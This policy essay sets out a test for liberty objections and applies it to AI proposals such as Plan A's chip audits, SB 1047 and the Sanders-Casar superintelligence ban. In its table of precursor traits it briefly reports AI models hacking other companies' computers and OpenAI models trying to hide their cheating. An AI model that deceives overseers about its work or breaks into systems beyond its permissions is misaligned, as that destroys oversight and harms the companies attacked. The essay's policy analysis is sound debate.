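An objection engages a policy if the person making it meets five conditions:

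1. She names the provision she objects to.
2. She names the liberty at stake and who would lose it.
3. She explains how the provision would cause the loss.
4. She compares the loss with what existing regulation already imposes.
5. She would object less if the provision changed so as to remove the cause.

Someone who says that data-centre inspections are a step towards tyranny has met only the first condition. Suppose she says that inspectors who can copy hard drives could read the patient records of a hospital that rents space in the building. She adds that fire inspectors have no such access, and that she would drop her objection if the AI inspectors could see only serial numbers and power use. Her objection now meets all five conditions, and a supporter of the rule can answer it or amend the rule.

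An objection can pass this test and still be wrong, for instance because the inspectors have no power to copy anything. An objection that fails may come from ignorance or haste rather than party loyalty, and a social media post has little room to meet the third and fourth conditions. The fifth condition is the most informative because it depends on what the critic does when someone offers her a better rule, so she cannot meet it just by writing more carefully.

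Supporters can fail the same test. They can offer a general reassurance, such as "We already regulate medicines this way", instead of examining a rule, just as easily as opponents can call it "tyranny".

### What Plan A would require

*AI 2040* presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Neither country trusts the other, so each needs to know where the other's chips are and how they are being used. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could be confident under the plan that at least 98.5 percent of China's AI chips were at sites where American auditors worked, and China would know nearly as much about American chips.

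A supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, divides data centres into two kinds. Companies would train models and run experiments only in research data centres, where American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would make sure that every company logged its activities. A public database would record everything that went in or out, including what the researchers did. Anyone could buy computing time in these centres and get the same access as a company's own staff. The models' trained parameters would stay in a separate database that no human could view.

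The other data centres would run approved models for customers, under rules that depend on what the AI is doing. If it is designing chip-making equipment or helping with research relevant to engineered pandemics, the data centre would have to log its actions. Chatbots and most business uses could run without records, but only on models behind the frontier. Guards would take some records from other ordinary uses to the research data centres, where safety researchers could study them.

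| Who | What Plan A would mean for them |
|---|---|
| Chip factories | Register, accept inspections and send new chips to audited sites |
| Buyers of AI chips | Register, accept inspections and get permission to resell |
| Data centres | Register, accept inspections, meet high security standards and eventually use chips that either government can halt |
| AI developers | Publish their algorithms and, after 2030, stop training new open-weight models |
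| Chatbot users | No registration, but possible records if they use the newest models |
| Owners of phones and computers | Nothing at first, and possibly taxes or altered chips later |

The last row is there because ordinary devices could in theory replace AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten. The plan suggests that governments might cap production of these devices, require chips that cannot train AI, or both, if production were on course to reach about twice its present level. At current growth rates, it would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

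Most of the monitoring in Plan A is of AI research, and none of it requires searching home computers. The provision on chatbot records comes closest to surveillance of ordinary people, because someone who discusses an illness with the newest chatbot could not count on the conversation going unrecorded. The loss of privacy compared with today may be small, since AI companies already store many conversations, and letting the newest models run without records would remove it. An objection to the provision on these privacy grounds would pass the test.

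### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander divides the harm a regulation can do into direct and indirect effects. A ban on cocaine directly stops people from using it. Indirectly, it has led to no-knock police raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug cartels. He thinks people who call Plan A a dystopia must have indirect effects in mind, since the direct effect is paperwork and slightly more expensive chips. He sees no reason why inspecting chip factories should have worse indirect effects than inspecting other industries.

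Based on his comparison with controlled medicines such as Xanax, he guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in how annoying their regulation is. The guess draws on three estimates. His own was a move from the 40th to the 75th, a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's was from the 60th to the 97th.

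Alexander also concedes that, besides the extra regulation, the plan's drawbacks include a temporary tax on consumer hardware and the ban on new open-weight models. The plan would force companies to publish their algorithms, which is meant to make up for the ban by letting other companies build similar models. He is less confident that this would work, because a government could adopt the ban without the publishing requirement.

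### Checking his facts

Alexander describes the regulation of medicines more or less correctly. Under the Controlled Substances Act, manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), keep records and admit inspectors, and the states keep databases of prescriptions. But the same Act covers cocaine, whose regulation is his example of a rule with terrible indirect effects. Xanax and cocaine differ mostly in how many people want to evade the rules and how hard they are to catch. That still favours his argument about chips, because only a few large companies make them, but it means that registration and inspection are not inherently harmless. The prescription databases have also served purposes other than medicine. In 2017 a federal appeals court let the DEA obtain records from Oregon's database without the court order that state law required.

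His complaint that critics ignored the January 2026 rules on chip buyers is weaker than it looks. As he mentions in the same essay, those rules were conditions attached to a decision to sell certain chips to China, whereas Plan A would also cover an American company buying chips to use in the United States. A person can consistently accept export conditions and reject domestic ones, just as many people accept customs searches at the border but not in their homes. Other chip rules have also met resistance. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have made even close allies invest more in American data centres before buying large numbers of chips. Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) suggests that officials may have found it too burdensome, though the department gave no reason.

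Alexander's claim that the government temporarily banned Claude Fable is better supported. In June 2026, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from the company's most powerful models, according to Froman in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. American citizens could still use the models in theory, but in practice two of the country's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

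The episode also supports Alexander's prediction that governments will restrict open-weight models with or without Plan A. Anthropic regained permission by demonstrating classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests so the model can refuse them. Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that this approach cannot work for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train the safeguards away.

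Alexander overstates his case on privacy. He writes that Plan A "calls for 'zero data retention' in consumer AIs", but the supplement only permits it, and only for models behind the frontier. He also says that AI companies already monitor conversations and report suspicious ones to the government. His evidence is a case in which OpenAI banned the account of a person who later killed eight people in Canada. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided not to. The case shows that OpenAI's staff read some conversations, which is troubling, but not that governments routinely receive them.

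His main claim still holds after these corrections. "Surveillance state" is a poor description of Plan A as written, though it might still describe what Plan A could become.

### The paper that did discuss a panopticon

People who associate AI safety with mass surveillance can cite *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to spread the idea of AI risk. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, unless that civilization is organized very differently from ours.

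Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home. Among millions of people, a few would have used one, and punishing them afterwards would have been useless. He argued that such a society would need to spot almost anyone preparing an attack and stop them in time. To show what this might involve, he described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. Computers interpret the recordings, and officers look at anything suspicious.

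He did not recommend introducing the tags now, and he warned that a despot could use such a system. But he thought protection from black balls was a reason to develop the capacity for surveillance, and that the strength of this reason depended on how likely a black ball is.

Critics including Brian Chau, who led the Alliance for the Future, a group that campaigned against AI restrictions, have warned of totalitarianism. This warning easily passes the test when applied to the freedom tag. The tag would take away everyone's privacy and go far beyond any existing law, and the objection would lose its force if the proposal covered only a few laboratories. The same warning is harder to justify against Plan A, because that plan monitors data centres instead of people.

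The two proposals differ because training a frontier model is still too expensive to do at home, so inspecting a limited number of large data centers might be enough. If a dangerous model became cheap enough to train at home, Bostrom's argument for watching homes would apply to AI as well.

### Powers in the wrong hands

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, made one of the most careful arguments against giving governments power over the technology in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026). The essay came out four months before Plan A and criticizes AI safety regulation in general. Anthropic had suggested that rules for the most advanced models might eventually resemble those for nuclear energy or finance.

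Patel argues that the terms such rules would rely on, including "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk", are so vague that an official could make them mean anything. A model could count as manipulative for telling users that the president's tariffs are misguided, or as a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. He says such a law would hand a "fully loaded bazooka" to a future leader who wanted more power.

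Patel argues that officials were already stretching laws that have nothing to do with AI, and would do worse with one designed for it. In its dispute with Anthropic over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon threatened the company with a 2018 measure for keeping parts made by the Chinese company Huawei out of military equipment, and with the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War.

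Patel's objection meets all five conditions. He says he would be satisfied by bans on specific harmful uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and laws against the government using it for mass surveillance. He also admits that coordination could reduce some of the risk, and that a single company able to build robot armies and superhuman hackers should not remain in private hands.

How much of this objection applies to Plan A depends on the provision. Whether a factory has registered is a matter of fact, which an official would struggle to turn into a judgment about tariffs. But Plan A also lets American and Chinese regulators ban research they consider egregiously dangerous, which is the kind of term Patel fears. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the evidence behind each ban would be public, so anyone could check the regulators' work. Public evidence would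 expose an abuse but might not stop it.

Patel worries more that AI will make surveillance cheap, whether or not anyone regulates chips. He estimates that the United States has 100 million security cameras, and that using an AI model to process one frame from each every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year. If the price keeps falling tenfold each year, it will be $300 million within two years. Opponents of a surveillance state therefore have more to fear from government use of AI than from a register of chip factories.

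The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has objected to government power over AI companies under a Republican president. In June it described the decision to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's models as arbitrary power with few effective constraints (Cato Institute, 2026). A month later, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argued that the administration's methods might be worse than a licensing agency modelled on the one for medicines. In October, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) argued more generally that policymakers had moved quickly to limit what AI companies could do but had set few clear limits on the government's power to punish those companies, and that this endangered constitutionally protected speech.

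Londoño names the power and the liberty at issue and proposes clear limits on the government. He says these limits are as urgent as limits on companies, so his argument is compatible with some AI safety rules. Cato kept making its complaints while Republicans held the White House, which is some reason to doubt that talk of liberty is a cover for party loyalty.

Séb Krier makes the most direct objection to Plan A itself, which is that it would not prevent governments from abusing its verification system. He singles out the network taps in data centres and the ability to shut down 90 percent of the computing power used to train models, but adds that such an apparatus "may be acceptable" with real mechanisms to keep state power in check.

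### Concentration and nonproliferation

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that strict controls would create the concentration of power that people should fear. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* responded to proposals for licensing the development of powerful models. He reasoned that if these models are as powerful as their developers say, whoever has full access to them has an enormous advantage. Licensing would reserve that access for governments and the largest companies and leave everyone else with restricted products. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and let many people study the models and build defences. An open letter from Microsoft (2026) makes a similar case for open-weight models, on the grounds that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure.

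Plan A expresses the same concern and goes some way towards meeting it. It predicts that by 2035 its proposals would lead to about ten AI companies, in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. This would spread power among companies, but nobody could run a new frontier model outside a guarded data centre, and the governments of the United States and China could halt the chips. These conditions should weaken Howard's objection but would not remove it.

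In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a wider class of policies, which they call nonproliferation. These policies try to limit how many people have access to powerful AI, and include export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will fail, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. As more people become able to train a capable model, a government that wants to stop them has to take harsher measures each year. Meanwhile, they argue, society comes to depend on a few suppliers and becomes more fragile. They would rather invest in resilience, through better defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

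Their argument is as much about whether the controls would work as about liberty, but they clearly address the policies. They also explain how inspections of a few data centres could turn into surveillance without any official wanting it.

| Objection | What it targets | Who would lose what | What would weaken it | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Orwellian dystopia", with nothing more | No provision | Not stated | Not stated | No |
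| Totalitarianism, against Bostrom's freedom tag | Constant recording of everyone | Everyone loses privacy | Monitoring a few laboratories instead | Yes |
| Patel | Vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" | Developers and users lose models that displease officials | Rules limited to harmful uses | Yes |
| Londoño | The power to punish AI companies | Companies and users lose protected speech | Clear limits on that power | Yes |
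| Krier | Network taps and mass shutdown of chips | Citizens lose protection from the state | Real checks on the state | Yes |
| Howard | Licences to develop models | The public loses access to full models | Regulating uses instead | Yes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Any limit on who can build powerful AI | Smaller developers lose the chance to compete, and society becomes more fragile | Measures that do not restrict who can build | Mostly |

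A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog falls somewhere in between. The reader wrote that Plan A would give the two governments "real-time universal monitoring of all compute". This is wrong about laptops and phones, but close to the truth about the chips that train AI. If the reader had written "all AI training", the comment would have met the first condition and could have led to a useful argument about the others.

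Only the bare slogan fails the test outright. This result may make the critics as a group look better than they are, because people who write essays explain themselves more fully than people who post one-line verdicts. Nobody has counted how many of those who called Plan A a dystopia could have passed the test.

### Whether a modest first rule answers a fear of growth

Alexander's reply works well against people who think Plan A would put inspectors in their homes, but less well against people who fear what the rules might lead to. A rule that does little harm now can still make a harmful one easier to introduce later.

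These people care about how much the rule changes the chance of a bad outcome. In an invented example, the chance that a government will use control over AI to crush its opponents is 5 percent without a chip register and 8 percent with one. The register then adds three percentage points of risk, even if it involves little paperwork. But someone who shares the AI Futures Project's fears might think that leaving AI companies to race each other carries a 15 percent chance of tyranny. If that is right, a register that helps to end the race could reduce the danger.

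*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the president can already take control of a company through the Defense Production Act or block its models with export controls, so Plan A adds little to these powers. One commenter on the response objected that people could reasonably disagree about this without misrepresenting the plan. The government's treatment of Anthropic supports both sides, because it shows that the power already exists and that officials will use old powers for purposes lawmakers did not foresee.

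To show how much monitoring people already accept, Alexander mentions that banks know about his $9.99 sandwich, but the monitoring rules for banks have expanded over time. In 1970 the Bank Secrecy Act required banks to keep certain records and report large cash transactions. Congress later added reports of suspicious activity, and after the attacks of September 2001 it made banks verify their customers' identities. The threshold for reporting cash stayed at $10,000 for half a century, so inflation extended the rule to transactions worth much less than those it originally covered. Patel gives another example of expansion, in which the National Security Agency used the Patriot Act of 2001 to justify collecting the phone records of nearly everyone in America.

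Other rules have expanded little since they were introduced. Decades of egg and milk inspections have not produced a police state, and the government lifted its block on Anthropic's models within three weeks. Anyone who argues that chip controls will expand therefore needs to explain why they would grow as banking rules did, rather than stay limited like food inspections.

One possible reason is that supporters want them to. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposed a much smaller measure than Plan A. AI companies would regularly report how much of their computing power goes to research on better AI, to safety research and to serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. This would not stop anyone from training AI, but Lifland calls it a "first step" towards slowing AI down and argues that nearly all the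 milder ways to slow it depend on this step. Alexander likewise favours reversible steps now that would make decisive action possible later.

Saying this openly is honest, and it would be strange to prepare for an emergency without preparing to act in one. But telling critics who fear the later steps that the first one is small will not reassure them. They need to know what would have to happen before the government took the next step, who would decide, and how a court or legislature could reverse it.

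The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, would let the executive branch temporarily restrict an AI model, but only with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision. Those limits would address much of what Patel and Londoño fear. It also matters which agency holds the power. A Senate bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most advanced models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Access to a model is different from access to its users' conversations, but people who remember the NSA's collection of phone records may want a different agency to have that access.

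Legal limits are less useful against the pressure that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because it comes from falling costs rather than ambitious officials. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every two years, a model that takes 5 percent of the world's phones and computers to train today will take about 0.3 percent in eight years. A law that covers only large data centres would miss more and more of this training, and the government would have to let the law fail or extend it to smaller machines.

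Plan A tries to avoid this choice by slowing the discovery of better algorithms, but its commitment to openness makes this less effective. The supplement estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects if nearly all research were public, compared with 14 percent if researchers worked in sealed data centres. Plan A accepts the leaks on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater worry than secret projects, and that public research makes it harder for governments to abuse their power. Openness would also make training outside the audited sites cheaper, and so lead someone to propose limits on home computers sooner.

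## Liberty objections checked against the text of two bills

Opponents of two American bills have said that the bills would criminalize ordinary AI work. That claim was mostly wrong about California's SB 1047, which reached the governor in 2024, but it is largely right about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Anyone can check the claim against the bills' wording, whereas arguments about Plan A often depend on how governments might fill in the details, because nobody has drafted it as a law.

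### SB 1047 and the jail claim

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered AI models that needed more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train, along with versions of those models that someone had spent over $10 million modifying. Few if any models were that large at the time.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable precautions. Outside auditors would have checked compliance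 every year from 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for later violations. A first fine could have reached $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power.

These were all civil penalties. The jail claim came from another provision in earlier versions of the bill that required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they had followed the rules. Perjury in California can bring up to four years in prison. In June 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator published a letter, signed by many AI start-ups, warning that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against the bill, and the claim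 spread among company founders.

Wiener replied in an open letter to both firms that the claim was false. Perjury means wilfully stating something you know to be untrue, so a developer who tested a model honestly and missed a danger would have committed no crime. Californians also sign their state tax returns under penalty of perjury. The Brookings Institution later listed the jail claim among several misrepresentations of the bill.

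The claim had some basis. California law treats stating something as fact without knowing it to be true as equivalent to lying, although a person who honestly believed the statement has a defence. Early versions of SB 1047 let a developer avoid most of its duties by certifying that a model had no hazardous abilities, which is hard to know. A cautious lawyer might have advised against signing. But a developer who was unsure could have followed the full rules instead of claiming the exemption, and the crime would have been making a false statement, not failing to foresee what a stranger might do with the model.

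Y Combinator's letter did better on the test for substitution than an unsupported charge of "tyranny", because it identified a real provision and a real liberty. But it was wrong about how the provision would take that liberty away. In August 2024 legislators replaced the perjury provision with civil penalties for false statements. After that, nothing in SB 1047 could have sent anyone to jail, and people who repeated the claim that it could were describing an earlier version of the bill.

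### Objections that outlasted the amendment

Other objections did not depend on the perjury provision. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harms, and it was unclear what a court would consider reasonable for such a new technology. A company could also have been sued over harm that someone else caused with its model.

This was a particular problem for open-weight models. The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies under the developer's control, so some critics were wrong to say that the bill required an impossible "kill switch" for models that people had already downloaded. But the developer would still have had to take reasonable care over what strangers might do after modifying the model cheaply, so publishing a model would have carried a legal risk that keeping it private did not.

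Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He did not mention jail in his veto message. He was right that the bill relied on size, though one can disagree with him about whether size is a useful warning sign. Party cues would have been little help to voters forming an opinion, because Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump that summer, supported it.

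In 2025 California enacted a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. Developers of models above the same 10^26-calculation threshold must report serious incidents to the state and publish safety information when they release a new model. The largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Companies face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Lying about catastrophic risk, which might have been perjury under the early versions of SB 1047, is a civil violation under SB 53.

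Legislators narrowed SB 53 further to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust one of the bill's definitions, a power that would have made it easier for officials to extend the law later. These objections were specific enough for legislators to address through amendments, unlike a general complaint about tyranny.

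### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act prohibits

Sanders and Casar have described superintelligence in different ways. Their official summary, released on September 3, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A press release from Sanders' office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". In a post on X, quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders called superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human".

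The sponsors introduced the bill on September 23. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

A model exactly as good as an ordinary person at most office work would fall under the summary but not under the bill, and it would be far less capable than the mind Sanders described on X. The bill is also somewhat unclear about which humans a model has to outperform. Today's models might outperform an average adult at most written tasks but not a specialist in each one.

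Besides the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more calculations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, and the research group Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. Stan reports that the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This gives the department, and therefore the president who runs it, considerable control over the pause's length, because an administration could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

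After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, they would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of experts would advise the department, which would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

The sponsors compare the maximum prison term of 20 years to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The term usually means that a government dissolves a company or takes away its right to operate, but Stoll points out in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that Sanders's office did not explain how it would work.

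### Whether the bill would outlaw today's AI

In November 2026 Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would criminalize AI that companies have already built. He relied on a separate ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", so his argument does not depend on today's models being superintelligent. The bill defines such a characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one.

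Casar, the bill's sponsor, told reporters that it bans systems with precursor characteristics, according to Roll Call. This matches Schlangen's reading, which a reader might doubt because Stan describes one of those characteristics, self-modification, as a warning sign.

For five of the traits, the table shows whether current systems have them, using examples from the sponsors' press release, Axios and Reason.

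| Trait | Evidence that current systems have it | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | The sponsors say that models can automate research to build smarter AI | People still direct much of the research |
| Hacking into computers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their models hacked other companies | None that is convincing |
| Deceiving humans | OpenAI's models tried to hide their cheating in the Hugging Face incident | The bill's authors may have meant only serious deception |
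| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | The sponsors say that people have used AI to create new viruses | Making a virus is not the same as designing a weapon |
| Changing its own functions | No example given | The trait may not apply to today's models |

Schlangen relies most on the first trait, which covers any system able to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. He cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the rate of progress doubled and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, the rate without AI would be less than 1.5 times the old one, so AI has made research at least a third faster. Lawyers could dispute whether a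 speedup of that size counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

Schlangen replies that the word "automate" does not need to meet that standard, and that the sponsors have already said models can automate research. He may be reading too much into their press release. "Automate the process" could mean doing all of AI research without people, in which case a model that writes code and runs experiments for a human scientist would not qualify. The bill would be clearer if it specified how much of the work a system must do.

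The hacking trait is harder for the sponsors to explain away, because they justified the bill partly by citing real cases in which AI models broke into other companies' computers. If the bill bans systems that can do this, it bans those models. One trait is enough to make a system illegal, so Schlangen's objection does not depend on the meaning of "automate".

He is also right that the criminal penalties are broad. He reports that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. An engineer would probably be safe if she had no reason to suspect that her model could hack into computers. But if she had read the company's own account of the model doing so and kept working on it, she would have much less of an excuse and could face prison. These penalties are far closer to the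 original jail claim than anything in SB 1047.

The bill may reach beyond AI companies. Read literally, "possess" would cover someone who has downloaded a capable open-weight model, and "fund" would cover an investor. A person who uses a chatbot through a website probably does neither. If the ban applies to models of every size, the bill could also outlaw fairly modest systems for deceiving humans, since even a weak model can write a convincing lie.

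Two of Schlangen's other complaints are weaker. He objects that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI builds better AI, but the first trait covers much the same activity without using the term. He also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. Many existing laws work this way, including those on possessing explosives, and a rule against AI that could kill everyone would be of little use if it applied only after the harm was done. People can reasonably disagree about how much evidence of danger should be necessary, but that dispute is about the bill's principle, and better wording would not settle it.

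Another argument supports Schlangen's conclusion, though he does not need it. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the sponsors' announcement. According to Axios, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as humans at most tasks. If he was right, Astra could have met the "match or exceed" definition in the sponsors' summary on the day they published it. The argument is less certain under the bill's stricter definition.

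### What the sponsors have said

Neither sponsor appears to have answered Schlangen's argument directly. According to Roll Call, Casar said in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. This is a fair answer to people who think all AI work would stop, since the pause has a size threshold, but it does not address the permanent ban on precursor traits.

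According to the summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, so a better answer is that a company might be able to keep a model by removing the banned trait. This could be difficult, because a model that can find security flaws to fix them can often exploit them too, and much of AI research is programming. Removing the trait might therefore make the model worse at ordinary software work. It is also unclear from the summary whether a company could avoid prosecution while it was making the changes.

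The sponsors could also reply that they mean to outlaw some of today's systems. Casar said that Congress should immediately ban AI "too powerful to control", and the press release cites the recent break-ins as proof that companies have already lost control. Someone who shares that view may see Schlangen's reading as a good reason to support the bill. But if that is their aim, the sponsors should say openly that the bill bans existing AI, because a voter who hears about a ban on minds "smarter than any human" would assume it concerns future systems.

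In an interview released on November 11, eight days before Schlangen's article, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican support. According to Reason, when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the original bill. A narrower bill could have the same problem if it copied the first trait without saying how much automation is too much.

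### Critics and supporters who passed over the wording

Conservative commentators varied in how closely they followed the proposal. The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026) appeared on September 9, two weeks before the bill. In it, Thomas Gallatin quoted the sponsors' plan to "temporarily pause advanced AI development", which applied to the largest models, but then told readers that there would be a moratorium on "all AI development".

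Gallatin argued that Sanders's real objection was to capitalism, and wondered whether China was paying for his "fearmongering". Neither point is about what the bill would do. A company can make a decision that affects everyone and then be unable to control the result, so it is consistent to fear both that companies are losing control of AI and that they have too much power over society, though Gallatin thought this contradictory. Gallatin concluded that a new agency would be a bigger problem than any realistic threat from AI, but gave no evidence about the size of the threat.

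Gallatin's doubt that China would honour an agreement to ban superintelligence was better founded, because the proposal does rely on such agreements. If they failed, American companies would have stopped while Chinese ones continued. Supporters would need to answer this objection whether or not Gallatin raised it because he dislikes socialists.

Stoll's article also appeared in a conservative outlet, the Daily Wire, but she quoted the official summary and accurately described whom the pause would affect. She noticed that Sanders's office had not explained the corporate death penalty. Politics alone therefore cannot explain the difference between the two articles. The lack of a bill text cannot explain it either, because both writers were working before the text was available.

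The technology think tank ITIF (2026) responded on the day of the announcement that "banning advances in artificial intelligence would be a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. "Banning advances" is a broad description, but the proposal would stop companies from building more capable frontier models, at least for a time. The lost benefits count against the proposal, and supporters have to show that the reduction in risk outweighs them.

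Some supporters also said little about the wording. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that a ban on developing superintelligence would be a positive change. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". These are reasons to want some law against superintelligence, but they don't show that this bill is well drafted. Its ban on precursor traits might apply to systems that these employees' own companies are building.

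Defenders of SB 1047 sometimes did the same. Wiener often presented it as a light-touch bill that asked large companies to do the safety testing they had already promised. But those promises were voluntary, and the bill would have added legal liability, annual outside audits and a duty to be able to shut a model down. Opponents who objected to these additions were reading the bill more carefully than people who repeated that it only required testing.

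A person can share the sponsors' fears and still reject their bill. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

Reason would probably have disliked the bill however carefully it was written. Libertarians generally oppose new federal departments, and Schlangen mocks the idea that saving humanity requires one. His conclusion suits his politics, but he is right that the bill bans possessing a system with a single precursor trait. Y Combinator had a financial interest in defeating SB 1047, but its letter was wrong about jail because of how perjury works, not because of that interest.

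## When it is fair to explain opposition by motive

Someone who dismissed Y Combinator's letter only because the firm invests in AI start-ups would have been right about the jail claim by luck. The same reasoning would have led them to dismiss every other objection the firm made, sound or not. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its source instead of the reasons for and against it.

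In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to one form of explaining opposition by motive, in which a person assumes that an opponent is wrong and then explains his error. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) recounts that Lewis named it after an invented boy, Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and heard his mother reply, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." He concluded that "refutation is no necessary part of argument".

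Lewis thought that motives could matter, but only after the claim had been checked. If a man says he has a large bank balance, we can find out whether this is wishful thinking by checking his sums. If they are wrong, it makes sense to ask what led him astray. Similarly, a supporter of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act who suspects its critics of protecting their investments should first check whether the bill bans existing models, as they claim. It probably does, so their investments aren't needed to explain the claim.

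Nobody can directly check the chance of an AI catastrophe, and most people have to rely on someone else's judgment. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, points out that we can't verify everything we hear, so deciding that a source is biased is a useful way to choose what to ignore. It is hard to know when that decision is reasonable.

### When the origin of a belief matters

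Every belief has causes, so naming a belief's cause does little to discredit it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if that were true, anyone who wanted to reject those views would still have to find flaws in Marx's reasons for them. Nor is a belief discredited just because the person would have believed something else if she had grown up elsewhere. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* gives the example of someone who would have thought the earth was flat if flat-earthers had raised her, which is no reason for her to doubt that it is round.

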